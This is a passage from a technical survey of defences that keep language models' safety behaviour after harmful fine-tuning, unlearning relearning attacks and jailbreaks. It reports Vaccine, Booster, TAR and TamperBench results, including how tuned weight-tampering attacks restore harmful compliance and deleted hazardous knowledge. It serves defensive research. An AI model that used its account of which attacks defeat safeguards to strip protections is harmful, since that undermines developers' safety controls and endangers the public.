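| Consensus | 82.74% | 45.16% | 43.05% |
| Diffusion | 84.38% | 44.46% | 38.71% |

Cao and colleagues attribute this result to the centralised network's poor fit to its training data. Its effective batch size was 2,048, and the optimiser did not use momentum, a technique that usually speeds up training. All three networks fall short of the roughly 51% that the paper cites as typical for small-batch training, so the comparison is partly between a badly trained network and two less badly trained ones. It is still a clear counterexample to the idea that the flatter of two adversarially trained networks must be more robust.

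The counterexample is still consistent with a link between flatness and reduced robust overfitting. The sharper diffusion network lost 5.8 points of robust accuracy between its best and final checkpoints, while the flatter centralised network, which had little robustness to lose, lost almost nothing.

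## Language models that must keep their behaviour after fine-tuning

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests. They then either let customers fine-tune the models on their own data or publish the weights so that anyone can. Fine-tuning can quickly undo the refusal training. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, cite an experiment in which fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on ten harmful examples raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.8% to 88.8%.

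Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so a safeguard survives it only if the model's behaviour is stable in weight space. To survive input attacks as well, the behaviour must also be stable when the prompt changes. Researchers can test a safeguarded model for both kinds of stability and so check directly whether they occur together.

Fine-tuning resembles the perturbation in SAM's objective, because a single weight change applies to every later prompt. But fine-tuning is not limited to a fixed radius. If each training step moves the weights by at most $s$, then $T$ steps can move them by up to $Ts$, so stability within a radius $\rho$ guarantees that the model keeps its behaviour only for the first $\rho/s$ steps.

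### Perturbing hidden features during safety training

*Vaccine* (Huang, Hu and Liu, 2024) perturbs a model's hidden features to try to make the model stable to weight changes. If fine-tuning adds $V$ to the weights of a layer with input features $h$, the effect is the same as perturbing the layer's output by $u=Vh$. This works for any number of examples, because each can have its own $u$. If the loss on an example stays low for every output change up to length $\tau$, it also stays low for every change to this layer's weights of norm up to $\tau/\|h\|$.

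During safety training, Vaccine computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the hidden features at every layer. It moves the features in the direction that increases the loss, by a total Euclidean distance $\rho$, then updates the weights using the perturbed features. This takes about twice as long as ordinary safety training.

In the main test, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B for 20 epochs on 1,000 examples. Most of the examples taught it to label film reviews as positive or negative, and the rest were harmful. A classifier judged the model's answers to 500 new harmful requests, and the harmful score is the percentage it judged unsafe.

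| Harmful share of fine-tuning data | Ordinary safety training | Vaccine |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 48.6% | 42.4% |
| 1% | 49.8% | 42.2% |
| 5% | 52.6% | 42.8% |
| 10% | 55.2% | 48.2% |
| 20% | 60.0% | 56.6% |

The Vaccine model's score was already 43.8% before this fine-tuning, so there was not much safety to preserve. Six points of its advantage were there even without harmful data. Making up to 5% of the data harmful hardly affected its score, but increasing the harmful share from 0% to 20% raised the score by 14.2 points, more than the 11.4-point rise with ordinary safety training.

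The direction of the perturbation mattered, as it did for image classifiers. With a radius of 2, gradient-based perturbations gave a harmful score of 49.0% and an accuracy of 93.6% on the customer's task. Random perturbations gave 56.0% and 73.8% at one comparable setting, and none of the random settings beat the gradient-based ones on both measures.

*Targeted Vaccine* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) found that perturbing every layer was counterproductive. The harmful score was 23.75% when all 32 layers of a model were perturbed and 14.60% when only about the first 20 were. The method selects a few layers at each step, favouring those where harmful examples produce large gradients, and freezes the rest. Freezing saves memory but makes it hard to tell how much of the method's improvement comes from better-placed perturbations.

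### Simulating an attack on the weights

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Booster*, perturb the weights instead. They minimise

$$L_{\text{safe}}(w)+\lambda\left[L_{\text{harm}}(w)-L_{\text{harm}}\!\left(w-\alpha\frac{\nabla L_{\text{harm}}(w)}{\|\nabla L_{\text{harm}}(w)\|}\right)\right],$$

where $L_{\text{safe}}$ is the loss on refusals and $L_{\text{harm}}$ the loss on harmful answers. The bracket measures how much one step of harmful fine-tuning would help an attacker. To first order it equals $\alpha\|\nabla L_{\text{harm}}(w)\|$, so Booster makes the harmful loss less steep around the released weights.

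They compared the methods on Llama-2-7B, again with film reviews and 10% harmful data. Each run lasted 20 epochs, or between 1,000 and 5,000 training steps. The entries are harmful scores.

| Fine-tuning examples | Ordinary safety training | Vaccine | Booster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 13.6% | 4.5% | 3.8% |
| 1,000 | 33.7% | 28.3% | 8.3% |
| 1,500 | 63.9% | 53.6% | 20.1% |
| 2,000 | 74.0% | 66.7% | 33.6% |
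| 2,500 | 75.3% | 73.8% | 50.9% |

Vaccine's advantage had almost vanished by 2,500 examples. Booster's lasted longer, but half of the answers from its model were unsafe by then. One would expect this from an objective that controls the slope at the starting weights, because longer fine-tuning moves the model away from them.

Booster is also sensitive to its radius, $\alpha$. With 1,000 examples, raising $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.5 increased the harmful score from 8.3% to 72.4%. The results depend on the customer's data too. When the harmless examples were general instructions instead of film reviews, Vaccine had a slightly higher harmful score than ordinary safety training (43.4% against 40.7%), and Booster's was only slightly lower (36.7%).

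Combining Vaccine and Booster helped a little. In a harder test with only 500 safety examples, the harmful score after 2,500 fine-tuning examples was 75.7% for Vaccine, 71.8% for Booster and 68.7% for both.

### Relearning deleted knowledge

Unlearning is meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. In a relearning attack, an attacker tries to restore that knowledge by fine-tuning the model on a few of the unlearned texts. Researchers often measure the result with WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge on which guessing scores 25%.

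Sheshadri and colleagues added targeted latent adversarial training to two unlearning methods on Zephyr-7B. During unlearning, they perturbed the model's hidden features to bring back the knowledge being removed. They then trained the model repeatedly on two of the deleted texts, for up to 20 steps, and recorded its best score. Relearning closed 74.7% of the gap to the original model when they had not used latent adversarial training, and 59.9% when they had.

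These percentages make the gain in stability look larger than it was. With gradient ascent, which raises the loss on the unwanted texts, the biology score rose from 37.4% to 63.0% during relearning. With latent training added, it rose slightly more, from 26.9% to 55.4%. With representation misdirection (RMU), which scrambles the hidden features that these texts produce, the cybersecurity score rose by 6.6 points with or without latent training. In both comparisons the latent-trained model ended lower because it started lower. Starting lower also left a wider gap, so the same increase closed a smaller share of it.

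Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, applied SAM to the same problem. Their objective is

$$\min_w\ \max_{\|v\|\le\rho}\ L_{\text{forget}}(w+v)+\lambda L_{\text{retain}}(w).$$

The forget loss is low when the model has lost the unwanted knowledge, and only this loss has to stay low when the weights change. The retain loss preserves everything else. The experiments used negative preference optimisation (NPO), which trains the model to make the unwanted texts unlikely. The table gives Zephyr-7B's accuracy on the biology questions, where lower is better.

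| Relearning | NPO | NPO with SAM | NPO with random weight noise | NPO with weight averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| 20 texts, 1 epoch | 43% | 30% | 35% | 31% |
| 40 texts, 1 epoch | 61% | 50% | 50% | 55% |
| 60 texts, 1 epoch | 63% | 55% | 59% | 60% |
| 20 texts, 3 epochs | 63% | 41% | 58% | 57% |

All the versions started from the same accuracy, so SAM did slow relearning here. Accuracy on a general knowledge test was only slightly lower, at 42% instead of 44%. But the protection weakened quickly. Relearning on 60 texts restored about four fifths of the accuracy the SAM model had lost, measured against the 62.5% that the original Zephyr-7B scored in Sheshadri and colleagues' tests. The radius also needed tuning, since 0.001 gave little protection and 0.1 interfered with the unlearning.

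SAM also helped against input attacks. Fan and colleagues searched for adversarial strings to put before the questions, and these brought back much of the knowledge in the plain NPO model but none in the versions trained with SAM or random weight noise. They credit the smoother weights. They also found that plain NPO barely changed the first few words of the model's answers, whereas the smoothed versions did change them. Both kinds of stability therefore improved together, although this is one attack on one model.

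### Basins in weight space

Chen and colleagues measured how far the weights of language models can move before the models lose their abilities. They added random noise to all the weights of models such as Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, then tested the models on safety, mathematics, coding and general knowledge. The scores stayed almost constant up to a certain amount of noise, then collapsed. They call the stable region a basin, and found that larger models had larger basins.

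The flat floor depends partly on what they measured. Their tests mark each answer as right or wrong, so the probabilities can shift without changing the mark. When they measured the probabilities instead, the landscape was smooth and had no flat floor. They argue that this threshold effect does not fully explain the floor, because the wording of answers often changed inside the basin while the final answer stayed correct.

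There was no basin in the worst direction, and a very small step destroyed every ability. Fine-tuning fell in between. For Qwen2.5-7B, the path to an official long-context version looked much like a random direction, while fine-tuning on ordinary instructions followed a narrower path. Ten steps on harmful data destroyed the model's safety but left its other abilities intact.

To get a guarantee for every direction, Chen and colleagues use randomised smoothing. Let $S(w)$ be a score between 0 and 1, and let $p$ be its average when each weight receives independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. If fine-tuning moves the weights by a Euclidean distance $d$, the average score under the same noise is still at least

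$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{d}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is again the cumulative normal distribution. No assumption about the network is necessary. Averaging over noise blurs the score, so a small shift of the weights cannot change the average abruptly, however jagged $S$ itself is.

The guarantee holds for any fine-tuning, but it covers only a tiny distance. For Qwen2.5-7B, Chen and colleagues established $p\ge0.9$ on a safety test at $\sigma=0.003$, and the bound falls to 0.5 at $d=0.0038$. The noise has a length of about 250 because it is spread over some 7 billion weights, so the model tolerates noise roughly 65,000 times longer than the guaranteed distance. If fine-tuning moved every weight equally, the guarantee would cover a shift of less than a ten-millionth in each. The bound also applies only to the model with noise added, and someone who has downloaded the weights can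 leave the noise out.

Chen and colleagues make a much weaker claim about input attacks. Their argument concerns only the first layer, where replacing one token with another has the same effect as editing a row of the embedding table. The new token must replace the old one everywhere in the prompt, because all its occurrences share that row. The two embeddings must also be close, as they can be for a word with and without a leading space, but most substitutions move the embedding too far. Chen and colleagues call the analysis heuristic and exclude attacks that greatly change the number of tokens. Stability near the current weights therefore gives a very small formal guarantee against fine-tuning, but no useful guarantee against most jailbreaks.

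They also trained GPT-2, a small model with 127 million weights, with Gaussian noise added to the weights. It forgot less during later instruction fine-tuning than models trained with SAM or dropout-style noise. This test covered ordinary abilities, not safety under harmful fine-tuning.

### Input attacks and fine-tuning on the same models

*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) makes the most direct comparison. The researchers applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, saved eight versions of the model for each method, and added one published model. They tested all 65 models against five input attacks and six tampering attacks, which changed hidden features or weights. The fine-tuning attacks used at most 16 steps and 128 examples. The table shows accuracy on the WMDP biology questions and a score for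 the quality of ordinary conversation for some of the methods.

| Model | No attack | Best input attack | Best tampering attack | Conversation score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.78 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.68 |
| RMU with latent training | 32% | 39% | 64% | 0.71 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.76 |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.76 |
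| Tamper attack resistance (TAR) | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.12 |

Methods that protected well against input attacks did not necessarily protect well against tampering. Representation rerouting, which redirects the hidden features that dangerous text produces, lost two points to the best input attack but 40 to the best tampering attack. RMU lost eight points to input attacks but held up better under tampering. Adding latent training to RMU made almost no difference to either result, whereas Sheshadri and colleagues reported an improvement on Zephyr-7B.

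Across all 65 models, the success of input attacks correlated with the success of attacks on embeddings and hidden features, and with the effects of pruning and of fine-tuning on harmless text. The strongest pattern Che and colleagues found in the attack results separated the two adversarial fine-tuning attacks, which train on the deleted material, from all the others. Models that are stable to hidden-feature perturbations thus tend to be stable to input attacks, but neither kind of stability predicts much about stability to weight changes chosen to do damage.

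Conversely, a model that withstands harmful fine-tuning is likely to withstand input attacks too. The stronger of the two adversarial fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best input attack on 64 of the 65 models, and at least as well as a separate set of attacks from the UK AI Security Institute on 60. However, TAR is the only model in the table that withstands harmful fine-tuning, and its poor conversation score means that it lost much of its general ability along with the knowledge. Most of the 65 models are also successive versions from the same few training runs, so they are less varied than their number suggests.

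Che and colleagues repeated the comparison on nine published variants of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, eight of them trained to refuse harmful requests. All eight were vulnerable to tampering, including those with latent training. Nine models were too few to show a reliable correlation between the two kinds of attack.

### When the attacker can tune the attack

Most papers that propose a defence test it against only a few fixed fine-tuning settings. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) instead ran 40 trials for each pairing of a model and an attack. It kept the most harmful result in which the model lost no more than 10% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Harmfulness is scored from 0 to 1, based on how fully and convincingly the model complies.

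At least one attack raised harmfulness above 0.74 on each of the 21 models, five of which were hardened versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Latent adversarial training, despite its success against input attacks, did not noticeably reduce harmfulness after tampering. TAR lowered worst-case harmfulness by 0.12, but its MMLU-Pro accuracy before any attack was about 18%, compared with 45% for the undefended model.

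TAR trains a model to resist simulated fine-tuning attacks, so its protection depends on which attacks are simulated. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), which introduced TAR, reported uneven results against attacks that train only a small number of added weights and against some learning rates not used in the simulated attacks. TAR's training did not cover input attacks.

Hossain and colleagues also retrained seven defences. Targeted Vaccine cut the MMLU-Pro accuracy of two Llama models to between 7% and 9%, no better than guessing, and harmful fine-tuning still succeeded. Booster left average harmfulness within 0.04 of the undefended level on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B.

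Booster did help when it was tuned against a weaker attack, limited to 64 steps and 2% harmful data. It lowered harmfulness after fine-tuning from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the base version of Llama-3-8B. Under the full-strength attack, harmfulness was 0.82 or higher with the same tuned defences.
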